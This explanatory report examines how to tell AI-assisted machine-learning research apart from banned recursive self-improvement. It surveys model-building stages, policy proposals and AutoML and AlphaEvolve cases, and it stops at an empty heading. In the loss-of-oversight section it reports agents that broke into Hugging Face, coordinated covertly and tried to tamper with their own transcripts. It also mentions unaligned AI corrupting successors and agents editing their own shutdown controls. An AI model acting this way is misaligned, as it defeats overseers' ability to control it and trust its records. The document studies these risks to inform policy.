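# Where AI-Assisted Machine Learning Research Ends and Prohibited AI Self-Improvement Begins

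## What does it mean for AI to improve AI?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a more capable AI system, which then does the same, and so on. Several proposals would forbid AI systems from improving AI systems, but developers already use AI at almost every stage of building a model. These uses range from programs that search for good training settings to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, running code and reading the results. Anyone who drafts a ban has to decide which of these uses it covers, and that requires some knowledge of how developers build models.

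### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most generally capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. They learn by adjusting billions of numbers called weights.

To build a model, developers first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and low-quality material, and decide how much of each kind to keep. They also choose the architecture, which includes the network's size, its number of layers and the way information passes from one layer to the next. Engineers write the training code, which spreads the calculation over thousands of chips and adjusts the network's weights as it processes the data. The first large training run, called pretraining, uses broad data and can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence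 explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour using worked examples, ratings of its answers or problems with checkable solutions. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific report of that name, reports that capability gains increasingly come from this stage. Evaluators then test what the model can do and how safe it is.

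At each of these stages, there are more options than anyone can try at full scale, so researchers test ideas on small models and carry over the ones that work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and attributes this largely to the combined effect of many incremental changes and only a few breakthroughs. An AI system could therefore speed up AI progress through a steady supply of minor improvements, without having a brilliant idea.

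AI can contribute at every stage of this sequence. A model can write training examples or discard bad ones. A search program can try out architectures, and agents can write and repair training code and keep training runs going. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and in about two hours Claude traced the fault to a single debugging flag. In post-training, a model's judgments can replace human ratings, and in evaluation, one model can grade another's answers. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that AI systems have also found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. AI helps to design chips as well, but new chips take years to manufacture, whereas a developer can use a better model for research almost at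 once. For that reason, Chan and colleagues focus on software, as do most discussions of self-improvement.

### Recursive self-improvement

In 1965, long before today's AI systems, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was optimistic about this, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

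Later writers have used the term in several senses. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, with a narrow sense in which self-improvement increases a system's capacity to improve, as opposed to its performance on tasks. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord uses it very broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains soon stop. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), the test is whether each system in a sequence can make the next improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and whether such gains continue along the sequence.

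Researchers who publish experiments use the term "recursive self-improvement" freely. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies that had run an improvement loop and reported the outcome, and in 90 of them the researchers applied the term to their own loop or system. Few such loops resemble Good's machine. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and placed nearly all of them under "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external test while humans audit the outcome. They reserve "open-ended" for a system that also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. A ban that used the term "recursive self-improvement" without defining it would be just as loose.

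### Why a feedback loop worries people

Speed is the most familiar worry. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, argue that once AI systems do AI research at expert level for roughly what they cost to run today, a single frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. That workforce would build better systems, which would enlarge the workforce, but ideas also get harder to find. The "returns to research effort", *r*, measures the balance between these two forces. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, keeps its pace at 1, and accelerates above 1. Historical estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year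 and a half, and what now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

Those are large conditions, and the estimates come from limited data and a stylised model. Chan and colleagues themselves list possible obstacles: scarce computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months however clever the researcher. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly, partly because evaluation methods may not keep up. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a sceptical review of the debate, describes the prospect as distant and stresses the wide gap between agents that answer engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole endeavour.

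If progress did accelerate, the problem would be its speed relative to everything else. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a mismatch in which consequential new capabilities are deployed faster than people can assess them and respond. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the mismatch alone does not show that safeguards are inadequate, since existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour and a developer can hold a system back.

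Loss of oversight is a separate worry and could arise at any speed. Chan and colleagues argue that as people leave the work, they lose the opportunities and the expertise to notice faults in it. They also point to an incident at OpenAI involving roughly 1,200 agents that were assigned to work on security tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. They were not building a successor, but the episode bears on how well a developer can supervise many agents, which it would need to do to supervise a research programme made up of them.

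A bug in ordinary software stays in that software, but a model that writes the data, code or grades for the next model can pass on its faults. Ord considers a deliberate version, in which a single unaligned AI corrupts all the AIs after it. Anthropic describes an accidental one, in which today's rare misbehaviour grows more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, warns that an outsider could also exploit this process by compromising a laboratory's internal research agent and subtly influencing the development of future systems. All three sources present these as possibilities.

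### From code completion to a closed loop

The following six cases show the range of ways AI is used in AI research, ordered roughly by how much of the decision-making the AI does.

1. In code completion, an engineer types, a model suggests the next few lines, and the engineer accepts or rejects them.
2. In hyperparameter search, a program trains many versions of a model with different settings, such as how far the weights move at each step, and keeps the version with the best score. People choose which settings to vary and what to score.
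3. With synthetic data, a model generates training data for a later model. Developers decide what to ask for and how to filter it, though they can rarely read more than a sample.
4. With AI-written training code, an agent receives a goal, for instance to make a training program faster without changing its results, and writes the program. A person reviews it, perhaps with help: at Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase.
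5. With AI-designed experiments, agents propose hypotheses, test them and decide what to try next. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, agents designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.
6. In a loop with no human decisions, the system picks the problems, runs the experiments, judges the results and trains a successor, which takes over. Sarma and colleagues report that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

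The order is only rough. A hyperparameter search can run for days without human involvement, while code completion needs a person to judge every suggestion. Yet hardly anyone finds the search alarming. Generating synthetic data takes no research skill, but it uses one model's output directly to train another.

It is hard to find a natural break in the range of ways AI contributes to AI research. Accepting a suggested file differs from accepting a suggested line only in the length of the suggestion. Anthropic's account of its own work runs from staff writing everything in 2021–2023, through snippets that people copied out of chatbots, to agents that work for hours and delegate to other agents. Any month chosen as the point where the activity changed in kind would be arbitrary. Hyperparameter search and AI-designed experiments follow the same cycle of proposing a change, running it, scoring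 it and proposing another. They differ in how wide a space of changes the machine may explore, which is a matter of degree.

The two ends should still be treated differently. A rule that covered code completion would interrupt ordinary programming at every AI company and add almost no safety, because a person still approves each suggestion and the work moves at a person's pace. The rule does need to cover the sixth case, which is what Good described. The practice has no dividing line between the two, so whoever writes the rule has to draw one and explain why similar cases on either side of it are treated differently.

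### Who does the work, how much it helps, and whether the help compounds

People debating where AI-assisted research becomes prohibited self-improvement often conflate three questions: who does the work, how large the gain is, and whether the gain feeds back into research.

AI's share of the work depends on which tasks and decisions have passed from people to machines. Chen and colleagues grade this share by who validates an improvement. In their scheme, a person may review each change, or may audit outcomes and control deployment while an automatic signal does the routine checking. If no person is involved in validation, the loop is closed.

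AI can do a great deal of work and barely change the pace of model development. Suppose writing code takes 30 of the 100 days between one model and the next. If AI made coding instantaneous, the cycle would still take 70 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when agents produced more code and human review became the new bottleneck.

Even a large gain may happen only once. Suppose AI assistance cuts the time per generation from 100 days to 80. If every later model gives the same help, each generation takes 80 days, and progress stays a quarter faster than before. Suppose instead that each model is a better researcher than its predecessor and cuts the time per generation by another fifth. The generations then take 80 days, 64, 51, 41 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 400 days. This could not continue for long in practice, because every training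 run takes some time. Ord makes the general point that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation falls rapidly towards zero. But the two cases look identical after the first generation, which takes 80 days in both.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement from most AI research tools, which improve the products of research, such as training efficiency, without making the research process itself more efficient. Recursive self-improvement uses that process to improve itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number that must exceed 1 for improvements to compound. It exceeds 1 when gains in research capability reproduce across development cycles faster than the remaining research problems get harder.

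Automation and compounding improvement can each occur without the other. A hyperparameter search may run unsupervised without making the next search any easier. In a laboratory where people make every decision, improvement may still compound if each model makes those people better at building the next one.

Most of the public evidence concerns how much of the work AI does, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude writes more than 80 percent of its merged code. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that showing AI assists research does not establish that improvements in AI reinforce the assistance, or that the process could sustain itself. Outsiders cannot easily check whether either is true. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting from the laboratories on how far model improvements trace to AI-generated ideas. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, existing evaluations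 measure components of the self-improvement loop but do not identify how a gain in AI research capability affects the productivity of later development.

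## Which proposals would ban it, and in what words?

None of the proposals to ban AI self-improvement is law. They come from scientists, campaigners and members of the US Congress, and their wording differs so much that the same laboratory work could comply with some and breach others. Some would forbid systems that can improve themselves, even if nobody uses that ability. Others would forbid the act of self-improvement, or only a particular end product.

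### Scientists' red lines

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a consensus statement in Beijing. Its signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, listed several "red lines" for AI development. One is that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human ...". This also covers an AI system creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a developer could not avoid the rule by calling the improved version a different model.

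The signatories wrote "should be able to", so the rule covers what a system can do, even if it never does it. But what a system can do depends partly on the resources it can use. An agent that writes good training code could train a successor only if it had several thousand chips and the credentials to use them. A developer might therefore comply by restricting the system's access to those resources, without changing the model.

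The Beijing rule's exception requires both human approval and human assistance. If the head of a laboratory signed a form letting agents choose, run and judge every experiment for a year, the agents would have approval but no assistance, so the arrangement would breach the rule. In Anthropic's project on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which is probably enough assistance. Most current practice would pass for the same reason. A developer whose staff gave only token help might also pass, since the signatories set no minimum.

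The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It leaves the choice of red lines to them, but its organisers' examples include a prohibition on systems capable of replicating or "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is close to the Beijing wording but differs in three ways. Authorisation is now enough, so the signed form would make the year-long loop permissible. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements, with no indication of how small they must be. The wording also omits the extension to newly created systems, so a developer could argue that a model that trains its successor has not improved itself.

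### *A Narrow Path* and "found systems"

In October 2024, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path*, a plan meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AIs improve other AIs. This condition is meant to keep the feedback loop of AIs improving AIs slow enough for people to supervise and understand. It is also meant to stop a determined developer from using AI to get around the plan's other limits, for instance by having it find training methods that extract more capability from a permitted amount of computing power.

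The condition bars AI from a major role in research or development that improves AI. It allows AI to write trivial functions and GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, to correct typos. A language model that trains itself by optimising its own parameters would breach the condition.

To exclude ordinary software, the proposal limits the ban to what it calls found systems, meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A programmer who writes a tax calculator puts in every rule and can point to the line that produces a given result. With a neural network, the programmer writes the architecture and the training code, but optimisation during training sets the weights. Nobody can read the network's behaviour off those weights as they could from the tax calculator's code.

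Under this definition, a hand-written script that tries a hundred learning rates and keeps the best is not a found system, so it may tune neural networks. A language model that writes the same script is a found system, and whether it may write the script depends on whether the script is trivial. A small classifier trained to discard low-quality web pages is also a found system. Although it cannot write code, it arguably plays a major role in improving AI if its filtering makes the next model markedly better.

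Critics immediately objected that the condition's burden outweighed its benefits. They argued that nobody could say where a minor contribution became a major one, so the rule would be either too restrictive to implement or too weak to be useful. For example, many programmers let an assistant draft a function and then edit it. They could have written it themselves more slowly, and it is unclear how much time the assistant must save before its contribution is major. Laboratories would also fight any rule that interfered so directly with their research. The critics considered the danger of an accidental runaway controversial and thought other measures would work better against malicious developers. They preferred a less burdensome plan based on testing whether developers can keep control of their models.

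The authors replied that the found-systems definition had significantly reduced the policy's burden. They wrote that the measure applied to a very small subset of AI activities and did not affect most innocuous software. A reader pointed out that the policy was still fairly onerous, because ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system run on weights found by optimisation.

The reader was right about the burden on AI developers. The definition exempts traditional software, including much of the automated search that developers used before language models, but it exempts no found systems, and almost all the tools now in dispute are found systems. The burden has also grown since 2024, although the wording hasn't changed. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80 percent of its merged code. At such a company, the exemption for hand-written programs covers a shrinking part of the work, and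 the treatment of the rest depends on the word "major". The reply also doesn't answer the critics' doubts about the benefits. Chan and colleagues' estimates give the runaway scenario more support than it had in 2024, but only under demanding conditions.

ControlAI has since moved from proposing to ban the activity towards proposing to ban the capability. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its guide for people who want to lobby lawmakers, calls for a prohibition on precursors of superintelligence "such as automated AI research and hacking". Before running an AI, companies would have to show that it will not use a forbidden capability. This would be hard to show for a general-purpose model, because the skills that let it debug a customer's software also let it debug training code. ControlAI reports that more than 20 UK parliamentarians backed its pilot campaign within three months and that it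 has drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, gave CNBC a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) described the summary for The Next Web, which had not seen the bill. Later press coverage mentions neither a published text nor the bill's introduction, so any reading of its terms relies on reporters' accounts of the summary.

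According to Stan, the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve or that alter their basic goals, their containment or the means of shutting them down "on their own". The ban would last until the government has safeguards in place and a new agency has given its approval. The part about shutdown controls is fairly concrete, because an agent that edits the program able to switch it off would violate it. The part about self-improvement is harder to apply because it is unclear whether "on their own" modifies it. If it does not, the ban could cover a laboratory whose engineers review every change a model proposes, at least if a court read "recursive self-improvement" as broadly as Ord does. If it does, very little human involvement might be enough to avoid the ban.

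Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) supports the narrower reading, describing the bill as targeting AI that improves itself and modifies its objectives "without human input". Input is a weaker requirement than approval, and much weaker than approval and assistance together. For example, an engineer who types a goal, starts the agents and returns a month later has supplied input.

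Khanna's own explanation is narrower still. In a television interview the day before the CNBC story, he argued for a treaty with China and for a bill by two colleagues, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reports that he described the target as AI that people no longer train and that "can train itself", which he said nobody can yet build. Training algorithms already set a network's weights. People write the training code, choose the data and start the run, and agents already do some of this work. Khanna's description therefore fits only a system that does all of it, the last of the six cases, the loop with no human decisions.

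The licensing rules in the same bill might have more effect than the ban. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models, and independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. A developer would need permission to train a successor model whether people or AI agents had written the code. Employees who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

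### The Sanders-Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was first proposed as a ban on a type of system, whatever method produced it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, announced it on 3 September 2026. The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention self-improvement. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under such a ban, a laboratory could fully automate its research if the resulting model stayed below that threshold, while a team that crossed it without AI assistance would break the law.

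When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, they had changed the threshold for superintelligence from matching human performance across most domains to exceeding it, and had added another ban. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that this ban would cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions.

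The sponsors and the press have described this addition inconsistently. A test of whether a system can modify its own functions would cover an agent that rewrites its own tools or standing instructions, as some coding agents can, even if the change is trivial. It might not cover a model that designs a different and much better one. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. That definition covers the model that designs a better one but not the agent that rewrites its tools. In a press release that appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar promises to halt the capacity of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans". Taken literally, that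 covers a program that trains a spam filter unaided, because the new AI need not be better than any existing one.

*Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a software engineer's blog post (Ganglani, 2026), paraphrases the clause as a system's capability to improve its own design without human intervention, and warns that automated hyperparameter search is a weak form of this. That is doubtful on Ganglani's own paraphrase, because an ordinary search program improves another model's settings, not its own design. His concern about the clause's breadth is still reasonable, since the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and the forced dissolution of companies. A court would apply the bill's definition rather than anyone's description of it, but engineers deciding whether to stop a project have reason to worry when the descriptions disagree.

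For large models, the temporary pause in the same bill would reach further than any of these formulas. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set its safety rules. The pause would apply whether a person or an agent does the work, but not to systems below that threshold. Since researchers test most ideas on small models first, a company could keep agents running small experiments throughout the pause, subject to the ban on precursors, and apply the best results to a large model afterwards.

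Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee. Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the proposal is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January.

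### Monitoring, and a call for limits

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Rep. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, would measure AI self-improvement without banning any of it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an announcement from his office in the summer of 2026, describes the bill. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, would track how AI systems "autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models". Its tests of a frontier model before release would have to cover the model's ability to do AI research by itself. Federal evaluators working with a developer under a testing agreement could also request the company's internal figures, including estimates of how much work is done without human review.

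This bill bans nothing, but it has some of the most usable wording of all the proposals. "Subsequent AI models" covers successors without raising the question of what counts as the same system. A company can count the changes that nobody reviewed, whereas it could argue indefinitely about whether a change was significant. However, companies would produce the figures by their own methods, which is presumably why the sponsors ask for the methods too, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would lower the count of unreviewed changes. The bill also gives authority only to request this information.

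*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responds to a joint statement by heads of state on 28 September. Brakel is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that has long warned about extreme risks from AI. He urges countries to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, and credits the call to Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. He does not define recursive self-improvement or say what the limit should be.

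Brakel's call to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement implies that companies already practise it. Khanna, speaking the day before, placed it in the future. They may still agree on the facts, because Brakel seems to include the AI assistance that developers use today, while Khanna seems to mean only a system that needs no people. Officials who adopted the term from both would have left open whether any company had to change what it does.

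### The words nobody has defined

None of the proposals makes clear what it means to "improve" an AI system. A change might raise a test score, halve the cost of running a model at the same score, or make the model better at research, and only the last clearly contributes to the feedback loop that worries people. The word also covers safety improvements. If a model writes training examples that teach its successor to refuse requests for help with weapons, it has improved the successor in the ordinary sense, and a ban read literally would prohibit this.

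The word "itself" is hard to apply because a new model has new weights, and may have a new architecture and a new name. If only changes to the same system count, the rule covers an agent that edits its own instructions but not a model that trains its replacement. A company could have two models improve each other without either improving itself. The Beijing signatories dealt with this by also covering newly created systems, and ControlAI by banning AIs from improving AIs in general. The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups Khanna consulted, instead restricts certain research no matter who does it.

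The proposals differ on who gives "human approval" and what exactly that person or body approves. Under Khanna's bill, a federal agency decides. The Beijing wording requires only a human, who could be an employee of the developer whose bonus depends on the release date. It is also unclear whether one approval covers a single change, a training run or a year of research, and whether the person must understand what they are approving.

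The proposals still leave unclear how much AI involvement is too much. Their drafters have used the words "major", "significantly" and "limit". The Sanders-Casar bill does set a numerical threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but it measures the size of a training run, not AI's share of the work. Whether that share is "major" also depends on how it is measured. If agents write nine-tenths of the code for a new model while engineers choose every experiment and decide which results to keep, the agents' role is major when measured by lines of code but very small when measured by research decisions.

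## Do hyperparameter search and AutoML already count?

Programs were improving machine-learning models long before they could write code. In automated machine learning (AutoML), a program searches for good training settings, architectures or training methods, and people use what it finds. A carelessly worded ban on AI improving AI could cover this routine work. The hard cases begin when language models do the searching.

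### Searching for settings

Two common hyperparameters are the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size, the number of examples the network processes between updates. People set both before training starts.

In grid search, a person lists a few values for each setting and a program trains a model with every combination. Three learning rates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and three batch sizes (32, 128 and 512) make nine training runs. The program measures each model's error on examples kept out of training, and keeps the model with the lowest error. The number of runs grows quickly as settings are added, and six settings with five values each would take 15,625 runs.

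Random search draws combinations at random from ranges that a person specifies. Nine random runs try nine learning rates, whereas the grid tries only three. If batch size makes little difference, six of the grid's nine runs add little, because they repeat learning rates it had already tried.

Neither method uses earlier results to choose the next run, but Bayesian optimisation does. Suppose the batch size is fixed and three runs have given errors of 12 percent at a learning rate of 0.001, 7 percent at 0.01 and 15 percent at 0.1. The program fits a curve that predicts the error at untried values, with a margin of uncertainty that widens farther from the tried ones. It might predict 8 percent, give or take 2, at 0.02, and 8 percent, give or take 3, at 0.003. One common rule picks the value whose error could plausibly be lowest, which here is 0.003, where it could be as low as 5 percent. The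 program trains a model at that setting, might find an error of 6 percent, then refits the curve and chooses again.

A hyperparameter search program treats the learning rate as a number to adjust, and could tune an oven's temperature in the same way. It improves an AI system, but it is hard to call the program itself an AI.

### Searching for designs

Neural architecture search applies the same cycle to the design of the network. In the best-known early version, a neural network called the controller generates each design as a sequence of choices, such as the size and type of each layer. A program builds the network from this design, trains it and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. An algorithm then uses the accuracy as a reward, adjusting the controller's weights to make the choices behind high-scoring designs more likely, and the controller proposes another design. Each update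 to the controller requires training a generated network to completion, as the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, reported a test error of 3.65 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. The network their search found was 0.09 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model of similar design, and slightly faster. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search used 800 GPUs, the chips on which most AI training runs, for two weeks, equivalent to about 30 years on one chip.

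The experiment attracted a lot of press and revived the field, but few groups could afford to repeat it. Researchers soon found methods that needed less computing. ENAS, a 2018 system, let candidate networks share weights, which made scoring each one much faster. Other researchers searched for a good building block on a small dataset and reused it in networks for a larger dataset. Reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that had trained the controller, became less prominent.

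Zoph and Le's controller was a trained network, so ControlAI's "found systems" rule would arguably have forbidden their image-classification work but allowed a random-search script that arrived at the same design.

Learned optimisers automate the design of the optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. People usually write this rule as a short formula, but researchers can replace it with a small neural network, which they adjust over many short training runs until those runs end with lower error. The learned optimiser then acts at every step of another model's training, so it is more directly involved than a search program that picks a learning rate and stops.

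### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to search through programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes a function that scores any candidate. In each round, the system takes an earlier program from a database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A Gemini model proposes an edit, and the system runs the edited program, scores it and stores it for later rounds. Tests that need little compute remove poor candidates before more demanding tests begin. The language model can also suggest changes to its own instructions.

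In an illustrative example from the white paper, the starting program trains an image classifier. In a single proposal, the language model deepens the network from three blocks of layers to six, changes the optimiser and adds a setting that discourages large weights. A decade ago, those changes would have taken an architecture search and a separate hyperparameter search, both forms of AutoML.

The most important result here is AlphaEvolve's speedup of a kernel, a small, heavily used program that multiplies matrices on Google's AI chips during Gemini's training. To run fast, the kernel must cut each matrix into tiles that suit the chip, and engineers had written rules by hand for choosing the tile sizes. AlphaEvolve used measured running times to write a new rule, which the researchers tested on matrix shapes that weren't used to develop it. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than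 with the engineers' rules, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

The gap between those two figures is another example of Amdahl's law. They imply that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5 percent. The saving in labour was larger. Novikov and colleagues say kernel work that had taken engineers several months now took days, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks.

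The method has spread since then. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), two managers at Google Cloud, announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for customers in December 2025, and general release followed in July 2026. Google DeepMind said in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report from May, that it regularly uses the system in designing its next AI chips and that Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and the report gives little detail about the baselines and no new figure for Gemini's training time.

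Other groups have built similar tools. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system made kernels in production workloads 1.5 to 2 times as fast and cut development from weeks to hours. *Waypoint* (2026) used an open-source version of AlphaEvolve to find a rule for splitting up matrix multiplications on ordinary processors. After 100 rounds, the rule chose settings 18,851 times faster than an exhaustive search, and the estimated running time with those settings was within 2 percent of the best. The rule also speeds up language models.

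### Is this already AI improving AI?

The strongest evidence comes from Gemini, whose models wrote a rule that speeds up Gemini's training. Google DeepMind said in its announcement that AlphaEvolve had improved the training of the language models underlying AlphaEvolve. Chen and colleagues call this the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development.

The argument also applies to older methods, because a search for a learning rate follows the same cycle as a search for a tiling rule. A better learning rate can help a model far more than a 1 percent saving in training time. If the tiling search counts as AI improving AI, anyone who wants to exempt the learning-rate search has to explain the difference.

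One possible difference is that people set the search space and the objective. In a grid search they set both completely, but with AlphaEvolve they leave much of the search space to the system. When AlphaEvolve was looking for faster ways to multiply matrices, the starting program included a hyperparameter search over two settings. AlphaEvolve changed the ranges of both and added eleven new settings, most of them for techniques it had introduced.

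People did keep control of the objective, which can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. By Chen and colleagues' definition, a search against a fixed outside test like this is bounded self-refinement, however capable the system doing the search. For the Gemini kernel, though, the objective was simply to run faster, and the same objective will work for every later model. Human control of the goal makes the system less likely to pursue something nobody wanted, but it does little to slow a feedback loop whose goal is speed.

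A second reply is that the search method does not get better at searching, which is true of the older methods. A grid-search script does not change between runs. Zoph and Le's controller did improve, but only at proposing networks for one task, and those networks were image classifiers that could not design networks themselves.

The reply fails for AlphaEvolve, at least in principle. Novikov and colleagues found that it performs better with stronger language models. On the matrix-multiplication problem, a version restricted to one small model did worse than the full system. Its predecessor, FunSearch, had gained nothing from larger models. A better Gemini therefore makes AlphaEvolve better at search, and AlphaEvolve can help build the next Gemini. AlphaEvolve never rewrites its own code, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recursive improvement can happen through a system of agents,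 people, automated tests and computers without any program rewriting itself.

In practice, the link is still weak. A kernel that shortens training by 1 percent makes the next model slightly cheaper to train, or allows slightly more training for the same money. It does not make the model a better researcher. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same general point about changes to a single component. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues suggested a more direct route as a natural next step, which was to train the next generation of models on what AlphaEvolve achieves with the current one. They had not done this.

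Some of the credit may also belong to the search procedure. Chen and colleagues describe a system in which a better procedure made up for a smaller language model, and they warn against attributing such gains to the model's own recursive ability.

The remaining reply is that the gains are bounded, and it holds up best on current figures. Genewein and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate a 1 percent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. Ten successive 1 percent savings would shorten training by just under 10 percent. Novikov and colleagues themselves called the gains moderate and said that the feedback loops took months. That delay matters as well as the size of the gain, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes both in its model of the loop.

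But this claim is about one kernel in 2025, and it could stop being true without any change in how AlphaEvolve works. Each component can only be improved so far, but a training system has many components, and the chips, compilers and training algorithms beneath it can be improved in the same way. Chen and colleagues list 2026 systems that search for new algorithms for training language models, which could affect what a model learns as well as what it costs to train. AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs a test a computer can score. Novikov and colleagues expect people to build more such tests as the results prove valuable.

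AlphaEvolve searches with a frontier model that benefits from the results, so the main reason left to treat it as ordinary engineering is that the gains are small. There is a stronger case for treating hyperparameter search and the older architecture searches that way, because nothing they produce can itself run a search.

A ban should exempt them on that ground rather than exempt "hyperparameter search" by name. AlphaEvolve largely rewrote the hyperparameter search in its matrix-multiplication run, and a developer could apply the same label to much larger projects. A safer exemption would cover a fixed program that tunes any model, and a language model that tunes something its own successors will never use. Klarna's model would probably qualify under the second condition, but Gemini's kernel would not. This exemption would still leave a loophole, because two models could improve each other.

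## Do synthetic data, distillation and AI feedback count?

A learning-rate search deserved an exemption because it produces a number, which cannot run the next search. That argument does not cover post-training, which produces a language model that can write or grade the next model's training examples. Developers use models this way in three overlapping practices: generating synthetic data, replacing human ratings with AI feedback, and distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs.

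### AI feedback

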